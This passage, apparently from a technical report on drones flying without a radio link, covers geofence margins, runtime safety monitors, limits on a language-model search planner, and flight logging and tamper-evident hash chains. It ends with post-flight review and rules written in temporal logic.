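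An aircraft may have several fallbacks, which can conflict. Suppose a drone is approaching both a slope and the geofence at the edge of its corridor. One existing design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it might avoid the slope by crossing the geofence. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but Hobbs and colleagues report that such a system takes much more time and money to develop.

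They also advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller that engineers can test thoroughly would be enough. The extra equipment adds parts that can fail and more ways for an attacker to get in. A drone that only follows fixed waypoints may need little more than a reliable geofence and battery check.

### The geofence margin

For a geofence, the safe set comes down to a distance. The earlier calculation of the room the drone needs to stop left out the time it takes to react, which the monitor also has to allow for:

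distance = v²/2a + v × t + e

Here v is speed, a is braking rate, t is reaction time and e is position error. The reaction time covers measuring the position, running the check and tilting the drone to brake. If the illustrative drone flies straight at the boundary at 15 m/s, brakes at 3 m/s², takes 1 second to react and has a position error of 5 m, it must act 57.5 m before the boundary. The distance depends on the wind and the drone's direction:

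| Direction and wind | Braking | Reaction | Position error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the boundary, still air | 37.5 m | 15 m | 5 m | 57.5 m |
| Straight at the boundary, 5 m/s tailwind | 66.7 m | 20 m | 5 m | 91.7 m |
| At 30° to the boundary, still air | 18.8 m | 7.5 m | 5 m | 31.3 m |
| Parallel to the boundary, still air | 0 m | 0 m | 5 m | 5 m |

The monitor has to take the drone's direction of flight into account. In the earlier ground-risk calculation, the boundary was 50 m from the route on each side. A monitor that acted whenever the drone was within 57.5 m of the boundary would stop it as soon as it took off, even if it was flying safely along the middle of the corridor.

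But with the reaction time included, 50 m is too little even in still air if a fault turns the drone straight towards the edge. Slowing to 13 m/s would reduce the required distance to about 46 m, but the whole route would then take 923 of the drone's 1,000 seconds of endurance, leaving little margin for a headwind. Moving each boundary out to 60 m is probably better, and widens the strip for the population count only from 300 m to 320 m. Neither change is enough in a tailwind, so the drone would also have to slow down when it has one.

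### When the position is wrong

Suppose the drone's satellite receiver reports that it is in the middle of the widened corridor at km 5, when it is really 200 m to the left and 140 m outside the boundary. The monitor calculates that the boundary is 60 m away, that the drone is flying parallel to it and that a margin of 5 m is enough, so it does not act. The main controller uses the same false position to keep the drone on the wrong line.

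Both programs work as designed, and a proof of either would still be valid. However, the proof assumed a position error of at most 5 m, and the real error is 200 m. Allowing for that error in the formula would put the trigger point 252.5 m from the boundary. The corridor would then have to be more than 500 m wide, which may include the valley's slopes.

Software can catch some false positions by checking whether they are plausible. If the reported position jumps 200 m in one second, the receiver must be wrong, because the drone flies at 15 m/s. But an error that grows by half a metre per second also reaches 200 m during the 400 seconds without a data link, and it looks much like the effect of a light wind.

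To catch a slow drift in the reported position, the monitor needs a measurement that doesn't fail for the same reason. The monitor could use a downward-facing laser to measure height above the ground and compare the result with the terrain map. If the map puts the ground 80 m below the reported position and the laser measures 30 m, something is wrong. This check works best over uneven terrain and may reveal nothing over a flat meadow.

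The drone then needs a fallback that doesn't use the position it has just rejected, which rules out returning home, diverting or flying to a surveyed landing site. It could descend where it is, with the risks discussed earlier, or climb until it regains radio contact. Climbing would break the 100 m height limit, so the operator has to decide before take-off whether to permit it.

Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed, because with a faulty navigation system it might roll the jet upside down and pull towards the ground. That rule is sensible when a conscious pilot can take over, but it would not suit this drone. In the valley, switching off a failed monitor leaves the main controller with no check, so a monitor failure should itself make the drone end the flight.

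### Two monitors tested in simulation

*The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (Duracz, Chandy and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor that calculates a simulated drone's risk of entering a no-fly zone. The drone estimates its position by matching camera pictures to stored aerial images. The monitor uses this estimate, the planned movements and the expected disturbances to predict where the drone may go next. If the risk is below 5%, the drone continues. If the risk is higher and the drone has enough energy, the monitor turns on satellite navigation to get a better position estimate. If the risk remains high, or there isn't enough energy to check, the drone changes course.

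In the reported example flight, wind pushed the drone sideways twice. After the second push, the camera estimate gave a risk of 30.9%. The satellite position reduced this to 1.9%, and the drone continued. One step later, the camera gave 27.5% and the satellite position gave 34.1%, so the drone turned away from the zone. The risk then fell to about 2%.

The monitor saves energy and avoids an unnecessary turn when the camera's output is uncertain. But Duracz and colleagues assume that satellite navigation is almost always right. If the satellite position is false, the same procedure could override a correct camera warning. The illustrative drone should treat a large disagreement between the camera and satellite navigation as a danger in itself.

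The monitor could also understate the risk of entering a no-fly zone. It divides the area into squares and uses the highest probability for any single square in the zone. If ten such squares each had a 4% probability at the same moment, the drone would have a 40% chance of being in the zone, but the monitor would report 4% and let it continue. An operator who adopted this design should add the probabilities for all the squares in the zone.

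*Design and Test of an Autonomy Monitoring Service to Detect Divergent Behaviors* (Almannaei, 2020), from the US Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT), describes a different approach. Its monitor runs a simulated copy of the aircraft with the same flight plan and wind. Every half second, it compares the two and alerts the operator if they are more than 100 m apart horizontally or 15 m vertically. This can reveal an unexpected change of route even if nobody has listed the possible causes.

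Almannaei tested the monitor in 39 trials, all with a simulated aircraft in place of the real one. A test director changed the aircraft's route or height 95 times, and the monitor detected every change. By the rule from the previous section, 95 detections without a miss still allow a miss rate of up to about 1 in 32, and many of the changes were similar. The monitor raised false alarms in two of 18 trials without such changes, which had winds of up to 10 m/s. Both happened just after take-off, and Almannaei suspects that the simulated copy didn't yet have an accurate wind estimate.

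The monitor runs at the ground station, so it needs the data link and would have nothing to compare between km 3 and km 9. Almannaei leaves the loss of communication to future work. Running the software on board would require a powerful enough computer and a change in how it handles alerts. After an alert, the simulated copy flies to the real aircraft and adopts its new route, on the assumption that the operator has accepted the change. On an unattended drone, an attacker's route would cause one alert that nobody saw and then become the reference for the rest of the flight. An on-board version would have to keep the approved plan as its reference and trigger a fallback.

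It could also miss the slow position drift, because the main controller would keep the reported position on the planned route, where the simulated copy would also be.

### When the drone has a question and nobody can answer

Some newer systems leave difficult choices to a person, which is a problem when that person is out of contact. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) presents CAIRN, a system for groups of drones that search for missing people. When a drone finds a possible clue, such as a hat, a large language model assesses whether it matters and suggests what to do. Because language models make mistakes, CAIRN limits which suggestions the drones can follow by themselves.

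One limit depends on how strongly the evidence favours a search strategy. If the system estimates a 65% chance that searching around the person's last known position is the best strategy, a drone can continue with it or switch to it without asking, but needs human approval to switch away from it. If four strategies have similar chances, the drone can switch among them but must notify the operator. Separate language-model agents also check for safety, legal and ethical problems, and refer the decision to a person if they can't agree.

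In a simulated search for a lost girl, a drone found a red hat by a lake. This made a search of the water more likely to succeed, but not by enough for the drones to change strategy themselves. A human operator approved the change, and a drone soon found the girl on the shore. If the operator had not answered, the drones would have had to continue with the old strategy.

CAIRN's interface waits for the operator's response. For a drone with no link, somebody has to choose in advance what happens when no response comes:

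- **Wait.** As with a lost link, this makes sense only if contact is likely to return soon, which rules it out at km 6 of the illustrative route.
- **Skip.** The drone saves the picture and location, and continues. CAIRN already has a queue for clues that would take too long to inspect. A picture taken at km 6 could be the first thing the drone sends at km 9, 200 seconds later in still air.
- **Return or divert.** This suits a question about whether it is safe to continue the current flight.

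When a new opportunity arises, skipping is usually best because the approved plan remains as safe as it was. Skipping would also help the injured walker from the earlier example if the drone's software could recognise that the picture was urgent, because the operator would see the picture at km 9 instead of after landing.

A missing answer must not count as approval. CAIRN updates its beliefs about the search unless the operator rejects a clue. If a programmer added a time limit and let the process continue when it expired, the system would treat a missing answer as approval. Notifications need similar care, because a message that arrives after the drone has changed its plan can't help anyone prevent the change.

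Cleland-Huang and colleagues plan to run CAIRN's language model at the ground station and a smaller planner on each drone, so a lost link would cut the drone off from the language model as well as the human operator. The drone would still have its vision software, the smaller planner and hard limits on height, distance, battery and permitted airspace. Those limits apply whatever the language model recommends, and they are the part of CAIRN closest to runtime assurance.

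Moving the language model on board might not solve the problem. In the simulations, each stage that used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, took 30 to 45 seconds, so the five reasoning stages would take two and a half to nearly four minutes. The illustrative drone would fly 2 to 3 km in that time. The researchers report that the system behaved as expected in their simulated searches, but they don't give a success rate or compare the system with a conventional search.

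### Needless aborts and missed dangers

Tightening a monitor's limits helps it catch more dangers but also makes it interrupt more safe flights. Suppose the illustrative drone's monitor checks its limits twice a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. It makes 800 checks during the 400-second silence, so about 7.7% of flights would end in a needless abort, or about three a month. If a real danger arises once in 500 flights, there would be about 38 needless aborts for each useful one.

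Needless aborts can cause harm. The drone lands somewhere it otherwise wouldn't have, and a crew has to drive up the valley to fetch it. Duracz and colleagues also warn that unnecessary corrections can make a stable system unstable.

The operator could require three alarms in a row before the fallback acts. This would remove most false alarms caused by a single bad reading, but it would add one second to the reaction time and increase the geofence distance from 57.5 m to 72.5 m. It would do little about errors that last several seconds.

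Almannaei's thresholds show the same conflict. An experienced safety pilot told him he would suspect a problem once an aircraft was 20 m off its route. Almannaei considered this too strict because ordinary variation between the aircraft and its simulated copy could exceed 30 m. He suggested 50 to 60 m in place of his original 100 m. If the illustrative drone suddenly turned at right angles to its route, it would be 71 m off course, and already past the 60 m boundary, by the time it was 100 m from its simulated copy. A monitor of this kind therefore can't replace the geofence.

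The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to acceptance of the system. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to decide that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

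This order suits an aircraft with a pilot, who can usually avoid the ground without help. Between km 3 and km 9 nobody can step in if the monitor misses a danger, so it should generally act earlier. The operator can still undermine the monitor between flights. After collecting the drone from a diversion site for the third time in a month, they may widen the limits without checking whether the alarms were false.

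### Dangers that nobody specified

The most serious objection to runtime assurance is that a monitor enforces only what somebody thought to specify. Hobbs and colleagues quote the view that specification is arguably the biggest bottleneck in checking autonomous aircraft. A monitor can also reliably enforce a bad limit. The height limit that stopped the Colorado rescue team's drone below a mountain peak worked as designed, and without a data link, nobody would have known it was preventing the search.

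Almannaei's method partly answers the objection, because it can detect a deviation whatever its cause. But it can't detect a danger that doesn't change the drone's movement, such as a group of walkers below the route. CAIRN goes further by using a language model to interpret objects that its designers never listed. However, when Cleland-Huang and colleagues asked a model whether a damaged blue bicycle was relevant to the search for a cyclist on a red one, they got one yes and one no.

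A system that can give opposite answers to the same question shouldn't be able to relax a safety limit. It could still make the drone more cautious, for example by suggesting a diversion when it recognises people near the landing site. The fixed limits would apply even if the system was wrong, and after a mistaken diversion the operator would have to make a trip up the valley.

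## Recording the flight so that it can be judged afterwards

Suppose the example drone never arrives at km 12, and the crew find it undamaged at the diversion site at km 8. The operator has to find out whether it lacked the energy to continue or the monitor raised a false alarm. Nobody was watching the flight, so most of the evidence has to come from the flight log.

### What a reviewer needs

| Question | What the drone has to record |
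|---|---|
| What did it try to do? | Commands from the main controller and the fallback, and what the motors did in response |
| Where was it? | Its estimated position and speed, and the raw sensor readings behind them |
| Why did it choose km 8? | Every option it considered, with the figures that led it to reject the others |
| Did the monitor have good reason to act? | Each warning, with the limit and the measured value |
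| Had something failed? | Faults, restarts and gaps in the recording |
| What happened first? | The time of each entry, on one clock or on clocks with a known difference |
| What exactly flew? | Hashes of the software, settings, learned models, flight plan and terrain data |

An analyst needs the raw readings to recalculate the drone's position if the estimate has drifted, as in the earlier examples. Operators may be tempted to leave these readings out because the estimates are easier to use and take up less space.

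A reviewer who wants to judge a rule as well as a flight needs to see the options the drone rejected. Suppose a 5 m/s headwind has slowed the example drone since take-off. It reaches km 6 after 600 seconds, with 400 seconds of flight left. The far end is 600 seconds away, home is 300 and the diversion site is 200. The drone goes to the diversion site. If the log contains only that choice, the reviewer can't see that the drone could also have flown home and saved the crew a trip up the valley.

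The camera and the flight computer often have separate clocks, which need to be checked against each other. If they differ by half a second and the drone is flying at 15 m/s, each picture appears 7.5 m from where the drone took it.

*Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) describes a robot log that links conclusions to evidence. Each recorded object or relation can refer to the observation that supports it and carry a confidence between 0 and 1. Every change creates a new numbered version of the robot's model of the world, so a decision can refer to the version the planner used. If the example drone rejected a landing site because it wrongly detected a vehicle there, a reviewer could find the observation that led to the mistake.

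### PX4's log format and what it leaves out

The PX4 autopilot writes its logs in the ULog format. According to PX4's *ULog File Format*, a file begins with a short header that gives the start time. It then defines the message types and lists the hardware and software versions and the initial settings. The rest of the file contains timestamped data, including sensor readings, radio commands, internal states such as the estimated attitude, later changes to settings, and text messages with eight levels of urgency.

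The format also keeps a log readable when parts of it are missing or corrupted. If the storage can't keep up, PX4 can add a marker giving the length of the gap in milliseconds, so a reviewer can tell missing data from a quiet period. Other markers let a program resume reading after a corrupted passage. If a crash cuts the file off in the middle of a message, the program discards that message and reads everything before it.

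ULog has no standard entry for rejected options or for the reasons behind a choice. The format allows new message types, so a developer can add one, but PX4's logger can record only what other programs publish. If a route planner compares three destinations and publishes only the one it chose, the log won't contain the other two. The predefined version entries also don't include a hash of the flight plan or of a learned model, so an operator who wants these has to add them.

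By default, PX4 starts recording when the crew arms the drone (enables its motors) and stops when it disarms. The log may therefore miss a fault during start-up. If the drone lands at km 8 and disarms, and a passer-by moves it an hour later, the log won't show that either. PX4's *Logging* lists settings for recording from start-up until the power goes off, which would suit an unattended drone better.

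### Storage for the 400 silent seconds

Suppose the example drone records 200 values of four bytes each, 250 times a second. That makes 200,000 bytes a second, or 80 MB during the 400 seconds without a link. A camera taking 30 pictures a second at 0.3 MB each adds 9 MB a second, or 3.6 GB over the same period.

The sensor data needs little storage. The full 800-second flight produces 160 MB, so under PX4's default storage settings a 32 GB card holds more than 170 flights, enough for over four months' work. If the pictures were stored on the same card, it would hold only three or four flights.

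Writing speed is more likely to cause trouble. In PX4's published tests of nine memory cards, average speeds ranged from 196 KB to about 1,900 KB a second. The slowest card could not keep up with the illustrative drone's 200 KB a second, and it paused for up to half a second at a time. Even a card that was fast enough on average would need a 100 KB buffer to cover such a pause. All nine cards were far too slow for the camera, which needs 9 MB a second, so the pictures would have to go to separate, faster storage.

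Sending everything by satellite is not an option either. Over a 9.6 kbit/s channel, the 80 MB of sensor data would take about 18.5 hours to send, and the pictures would take nearly five weeks. During the silence, the channel could carry 480 KB, or 0.6% of the sensor data, so only a summary can arrive before the drone lands.

### What to keep at full rate

Some values can be recorded less often than 250 times a second. Vibration and motor commands change within milliseconds, while battery temperature changes over minutes. If 40 of the 200 values stay at the full rate and the other 160 are recorded ten times a second, the drone records about 46 KB a second, or 19 MB during the time without a link. This rate is close to PX4's default of around 50 KB a second. PX4 lets the operator set the rate separately for each type of message. ArduPilot's *Downloading and Analyzing Data Logs in Mission Planner*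 describes a switch that pauses the continuous sensor streams but still records events, mode changes and warnings.

Storing fewer pictures would save the most space. The drone could keep the last 20 seconds of full-rate pictures (180 MB) in temporary memory, continually overwriting the oldest. When the monitor raised a warning, the drone would save those pictures and the next 20 seconds of them, 360 MB in total. If it otherwise kept one picture a second, a flight with one warning would store about 480 MB from the silent stretch instead of 3.6 GB.

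The weakness is that the software has to recognise an event before it can save the pictures around it. A slow position drift might never trigger a warning, and an error that stopped the monitor from detecting a danger would also keep the evidence out of the log. The drone should therefore record some data continuously, and it could save a few short full-rate sequences at random times. Faults, warnings and commands take up little space, so the drone should record all of them.

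### Protecting the log from loss

Crewed aircraft carry recorders that can survive a crash. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that these recorders typically hold the last 17 to 25 hours, while a car's recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds would cover only the last 450 m of the illustrative flight, too little to show a drift that began at km 3.

Many small drones protect their flight logs much less well than airliners do. *Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV* (2023) describes how investigators took a microSD card out of a drone and used its flight logs to reconstruct a flight of 2 minutes 26 seconds. A removable card makes this easy, but a crash can throw the card clear of the drone, and it may never be found. An airliner's recorder weighs several kilograms, which is too much for an 8 kg drone. A lighter option is a second memory chip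 in a padded, heat-resistant case, away from the battery, with a small reserve of power to finish writing the log if the main supply fails.

Some drones leave no flight record to recover. *Organizational and Socio-Technical Challenges in UAV Incidents* (Grispos, Doctor and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion among 14 American practitioners from industry and government. Participants said that many cheap drones record no flight information and that operators often discard a drone after an incident. The researchers took handwritten notes instead of recording the discussion, so the findings show what these practitioners encounter but not how often. An inspection company can avoid the first problem by buying drones that record their flights. If an armed drone destroys itself in an attack, only data it sent earlier would survive.

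Routine cleaning can also delete evidence. PX4 stores logs in one kind of folder when it knows the date and another when it doesn't. When the card fills up, it normally deletes the oldest logs first, but it starts with the kind of folder it is not currently using. A drone that starts without a valid clock may therefore delete a recent, dated log. After any unusual flight, the crew should copy the log before the drone flies again.

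Sending a copy of the log after km 9 protects the record if the drone crashes near the end. The drone has about 200 seconds of contact before landing, so it would need to send 400 KB a second to transfer all 80 MB. At 50 KB a second, the rate PX4 requires for sending its log live, it could transfer only 10 MB, so it should send the faults, warnings and decisions first, then the sensor data around them. Live log transmission alone would send only what the drone recorded after km 9, not the backlog from the valley.

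### Detecting alterations

An operator whose drone has injured someone may have a reason to change the log, as may an attacker who wants to hide an intrusion. *Traceable World State* uses a chain of hashes to make changes visible. Leaving out a format number, the hash of record i is:

hᵢ = SHA-256(i, hᵢ₋₁, uᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the content of the record, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous record, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone replaces a battery warning in record 250 with a normal reading, the stored hash no longer matches the record. If they recalculate that hash, it no longer matches the copy in record 251, so they would have to recalculate every later hash in the file as well.

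Someone who alters a record in the hash chain can also recalculate all the later hashes, because the method is public. The new chain will be consistent but have a different final hash, which somebody will notice only if they have a trusted copy of the original one. Someone could also delete the records of the last 30 seconds before a crash, and the shorter chain would still be valid.

With a trusted final hash, a reviewer can show that the records up to that point have the same content and order as when the drone calculated the hash. The chain does not establish:

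- who wrote the records
- whether the sensor readings were correct
- whether the software left anything out
- what happened after the last trusted hash

Li tested the method on 103 recordings of a simulated humanoid robot. The software detected all 412 deliberate corruptions and needed 1.72% more storage than an ordinary log. However, in a separate test, writing 500 records one at a time took 52 seconds because the program checked the entire chain before each addition. Li accepts that this is too slow for rapid data. The illustrative drone could instead hash its data in one-second blocks and keep only the latest hash in memory. The 400 hashes made during the silence, at 32 bytes each, would total less than 13 KB.

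This makes a slow satellite channel useful even though it can't carry the log, because it can carry a 32-byte hash every minute. If the client or an insurer also receives the hashes, the operator can't later replace the log without creating a mismatch. A drone with no channel at all can send its first hash from the silent stretch at km 9, which protects the earlier records from later changes.

*NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked hashes to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping and describes later defences against a compromised computer. In Schneier and Kelsey's method, an attacker who takes over the machine can't secretly alter entries made before the takeover. The usual way to do this is to change the secret key after each entry and erase the old one. If malware took over the drone at km 5, it could forge every later entry but not the record of km 4. A dishonest operator can also show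 different logs to different people, which independent witnesses can prevent by signing the same hash.

A digital signature shows that a log was signed with a particular secret key, ideally one kept in a chip that never releases it. Even then, compromised flight software could use the chip to sign false records. Encryption hides a log's contents but doesn't prove who wrote them. PX4's *Log Encryption* describes a feature that is off by default, requires custom firmware and encrypts each log with the help of a public key. Anyone who has that key could make a false log that decrypts normally.

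*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) argues that people trust an aircraft's flight recorder because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. A log that the operator's own software writes is more like a logbook kept by the crew. Chained hashes protect entries after they are written, but someone other than the operator still has to check which software wrote them.

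### Handling a recovered drone

Mantas and Patsakis (2021), in *Who Watches the New Watchmen?*, list the ground station, phones, cloud storage and captured network traffic as sources of evidence for investigators besides the drone itself. These are valuable when the drone is missing. When it is recovered, they may contradict its log, and the investigator then has to decide which to trust. On the illustrative flight, an investigator can check the drone's log against the ground station's records for the first and last 3 km, but the ground station has no record of the 6 km between them.

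Many drones also accept commands without checking who sent them, so a log may show that the drone received an order to turn but not whether the operator or an intruder sent it. Mantas and Patsakis recommend authenticating commands cryptographically, which would prevent many such attacks and help investigators.

The first person to reach the drone can accidentally destroy evidence. Mantas and Patsakis warn that switching on a drone can erase its previous flight log, citing earlier work on a DJI Phantom 3. They also recommend shielding the drone from radio signals if an investigator has to switch it on. The illustrative crew should photograph the drone where it landed, disconnect the power if that is safe, and remove the card. The crew can then copy the card without writing to it, record the hash, and note everyone who handles the evidence. Even if nobody expects a court case, a reviewer may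 later need this custody record to help determine whether damage happened in flight or in transit.

### The ethical black box and IEEE 7001

Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* that every robot should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. They argued that without one, investigators would struggle to find out why a robot caused an accident and who was responsible.

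Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a draft open standard. The standard covers robots that interact directly with people, but much of it would suit drones. The recorder takes data from the robot and sends nothing back, so it should not affect the robot's behaviour. It can store sensor readings, pictures, commands, the state of the wireless connection and a code for each decision. The robot can also give a reason for the decision, such as "obstacle detected", but this is optional.

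A drone would need stricter recording than the draft suggests. The draft records movements and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds, in which the illustrative drone flies 30 m, and pictures every 10 seconds, in which it flies 150 m. The draft's checksums can catch accidental damage, but they are not cryptographic and would not stop a forger.

So far, researchers have used the ethical black box, a recorder for robots, mainly in prototypes and exercises. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) mentions versions for two small robots, the e-puck and MIRO. The Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots* describes a presentation to robotics experts and policy makers at a British parliamentary group's roundtable. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues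 (2024) staged an accident, which volunteer investigators then examined using the recorder's data and interviews. These trials are useful practice, but they do not show that the recorder would survive a crash or that manufacturers will fit one.

The transparency standard IEEE (2021) published as IEEE 7001 says what investigators should be able to obtain but leaves the design to the manufacturer. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which sets separate levels for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. These are the levels for investigators, in shortened form, with each including the ones below it:

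| Level | Requirement | A drone with PX4's standard log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording that can replay the situation around the robot | Needs stored pictures or similar data |
| 2 | A timestamped log of sensor readings, commands and motor outputs | Yes |
| 3 | An open or industry-standard format that includes high-level decisions | Arguably, since the format is public and the log can include mode changes |
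| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | Not by default |
| 5 | Tools that display the log | Tools exist, but this level also requires level 4 |

Moving from level 3 to level 4 matters most when nobody watched the flight. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* similarly notes that simple recorders in driverless cars showed what went wrong but not why.

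The reason a drone records for a decision can be misleading. *IEEE P7001* notes that a system's explanation is an interpretation and may introduce errors, and that neural networks are especially hard to explain. For a learned component, the drone should therefore save the exact input and the model's hash, so that an analyst can rerun the decision rather than having to trust a recorded reason such as "landing site unsafe".

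An operator learns little from a claim of compliance with IEEE 7001 alone, because under the draft a system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one of the five groups. For users, that can mean providing a manual. The operator should ask what level the system reaches for investigators. Academic work has taken up the standard, including *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), but this doesn't show that drone manufacturers use it.

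### The privacy objection

At full rate, the illustrative drone's 40 monthly flights would produce 144 GB of pictures from the silent stretch alone. Some would show people at the farmhouse or walkers who have no connection with the pipeline. A log without pictures can also expose private information. *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Forensic Investigation Process* (2018) describes a DJI Phantom 3 that held records of earlier flights as well as the one under investigation, and warns that such records could reveal a user's home address, friends and associates.

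This is a good argument against keeping every picture, but a much weaker one against recording motor commands and battery levels. The operator could keep the sensor data for as long as the law requires flight records, and delete most pictures after a month unless the review finds something unusual. Encryption can limit access in the meantime, and the operator could give half of the key to someone outside the company. IEEE Spectrum reports that IEEE 1616.1, a 2023 standard for recorders in automated vehicles, is also meant to improve crash information while protecting privacy and limiting access.

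If the hash chain contains a hash of each picture instead of the picture itself, the operator can delete a picture without breaking the chain and still verify the remaining log. A reviewer would see that the picture once existed, and the operator could record who deleted it and why.

Some evidence will still be lost. If a walker complains six weeks later that the drone nearly hit them, the picture that could show whether it did may be gone. A longer retention period would help the walker but would also mean keeping pictures of many people who never complain. The operator should set the period before the first flight, since deciding after an accident to delete pictures could look like destroying evidence.

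### What the sensors missed

Even a complete and unaltered log contains only what reached the drone's sensors. Mantas and Patsakis point out that false satellite signals can put the recorded position in doubt. The drone would store the false position, and the hash chain would not reveal the error because it only detects changes made after the data was recorded.

Objects missing from the log are harder to discover than wrong measurements in it. If the camera can't resolve a thin cable, the log may show a clear path followed by a sudden impact, but the crew can still find the cable by inspecting the crash site. A near miss may leave no damage to prompt a search. If the illustrative drone has its camera pointed at the pipeline when it passes 20 m below a rescue helicopter, its log may show an uneventful flight, and the operator will learn of the near miss only if the helicopter's crew or someone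 on the ground reports it.

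## Reviewing the flight and deciding on the next one

In the post-flight review, the operator has to decide on the next flight using the log and any reports from people who saw the drone. The illustrative drone flies 40 times a month, so its operator has an average of 18 hours to make each decision.

A full review has seven steps:

1. Recover the log and check that it is complete.
2. Compare the path the drone flew with the plan.
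3. Run automatic checks of the plan's rules.
4. Examine warnings and near misses.
5. Replay doubtful moments in simulation.
6. Assign causes.
7. Release the drone, restrict it or ground it.

### From the memory card to a decision

The crew should secure the log before doing anything else, because a recorder that keeps running can record over earlier data. In January 2024, a panel blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 soon after take-off. The cockpit voice recorder kept running after the landing and recorded over the audio of the accident. Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss*, reports that this loss prompted the FAA to take action to preserve such recordings.

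Checking that a flight record is complete mostly means counting its readings. At 250 readings a second, the record of an 800-second flight should contain 200,000 readings of each full-rate value, and someone has to explain any shortfall. EASA expects offshore helicopter operators to be able to notice within 22 days, or before ten more flights, that an aircraft has stopped supplying data. The illustrative drone makes ten flights in about a week, and nobody watches the middle of those flights, so its operator should count the readings after every one.

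The reviewer can find a wrong turn by comparing the recorded path with the plan, but detecting the slow position drift described earlier requires a reference from outside the drone. If the log puts the drone at the centre of the landing pad and the crew find it 9 m to the east, its position estimate was off by 9 m at the end of the flight. Pictures of pipeline valves at known locations allow the same check between km 3 and km 9.

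For each warning, the reviewer has to check whether the danger was real. Near misses may not have triggered a warning, so it helps to list how close the drone came to each limit on every flight. If a drone stayed inside the geofence but came within 2 m of it, the operator should still find out why it flew so close.

Simulation can help with reviewing decisions that look doubtful afterwards. In the earlier example, a 5 m/s headwind made the drone divert from km 6 to the site at km 8 when it still had enough energy to fly home, so the crew may feel that their drive up the valley was unnecessary. Replaying the decision with other winds shows that diverting was the safer choice. If the wind had dropped completely, the flight home would have taken all 400 seconds that the battery had left, whereas the diversion site would have stayed within reach until the headwind doubled to 10 m/s.

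One replay may not reproduce a fault that depends on timing. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a fault in PX4. When the operator orders a pause, the drone occasionally switches to hold mode but keeps flying towards its next waypoint. In a replay with slightly different timing, the drone could stop normally, so the reviewer should repeat the replay with varied timing, as in the link-loss tests. The reviewer should also compare the recorded mode with the recorded speed, because the drone would seem to have stopped if the reviewer checked only the mode.

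The causes the reviewer assigns should include something the operator can change. "Strong wind" may be true, but nobody can change the wind. It is more useful to ask why the plan allowed a take-off with that forecast, and why the tests did not reveal the problem. The decision then depends largely on how well the reviewer understands the cause:

| Finding | Decision | Before normal flights resume |
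|---|---|---|
| Complete log, every warning explained | Release | Nothing further |
| Known cause that arises only in some conditions, such as a late diversion in strong wind | Restrict the drone to lighter winds | The corrected software passes the earlier tests and a replay of this flight |
| Unknown cause, long gap in the log, or a crossing of the outer geofence | Ground | Somebody finds the cause, or adds a protection that works whatever the cause |

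The reviewer also has to decide which drones the decision covers, because a loose antenna affects only one drone but a software fault affects every drone running the same version.

### A rule in temporal logic

Helicopter operators already run automatic checks on recorded flights. *GM2 SPA.HOFO.145 Flight data monitoring (FDM) programme*, guidance from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, lists checks and the measurements each one needs. For example, one check finds pilots who turn downwind too early by using airspeed, ground speed and elapsed time to detect downwind flight within 60 seconds of take-off.

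Rules about order and duration are easy to misread when they are written in ordinary language. In the illustrative flight plan, the drone must give up if the wind exceeds 8 m/s for 10 seconds, but the plan doesn't specify how quickly it must respond. The author would have to specify the response time in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about values that change over time. It combines simple comparisons with logical operators such as "and" and "not", and with temporal operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" (*A Signal Temporal Logic Motion Planner for Bird Diverter Installation Tasks*, 2022). One formula can contain several requirements, such as visiting two regions every 10 seconds while always staying at least 1 m from a third (*A Signal Temporal Logic Approach for Task-Based Coordination of Multi-Aerial Systems*, 2024).

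If the operator gives the drone 5 seconds to respond, the wind rule becomes:

□ ( □[0,10] (w > 8) → ◇[10,15] (m = divert) )

Here w is the wind speed in m/s and m is the flight mode. The square means "always", the diamond means "at least once", and the brackets give an interval in seconds from the moment being checked. In words, whenever the wind stays above 8 m/s for 10 seconds, the drone must be diverting at some point within the next 5 seconds.

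This is part of an invented log:

| Seconds after km 3 | Wind (m/s) | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.4 | Route |
| 105 | 8.6 | Route |
| 110 | 9.1 | Route |
| 115 | 8.8 | Route |
| 120 | 8.3 | Route |
| 125 | 7.9 | Divert |

The software tests each row as a possible start. The condition fails immediately at row 100, because the wind is below 8 m/s. Starting from row 105, the wind is too strong at 105, 110 and 115, so the drone must be diverting by 120. It is still on its route at 120, so it has broken the rule. A person skimming the log would see strong wind followed by a diversion, and might well pass the flight.

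The formula is precise, but it may not express what the operator wants. If the reading at 110 had been 7.9, the wind would not have stayed strong for 10 unbroken seconds and the flight would have passed, even though the wind from 105 to 120 would still have averaged 8.4 m/s. A rule about average wind would catch that case. Liang and colleagues point out that writing temporal-logic rules for autopilots is slow and error-prone, and requires detailed knowledge of the code and the intended behaviour.

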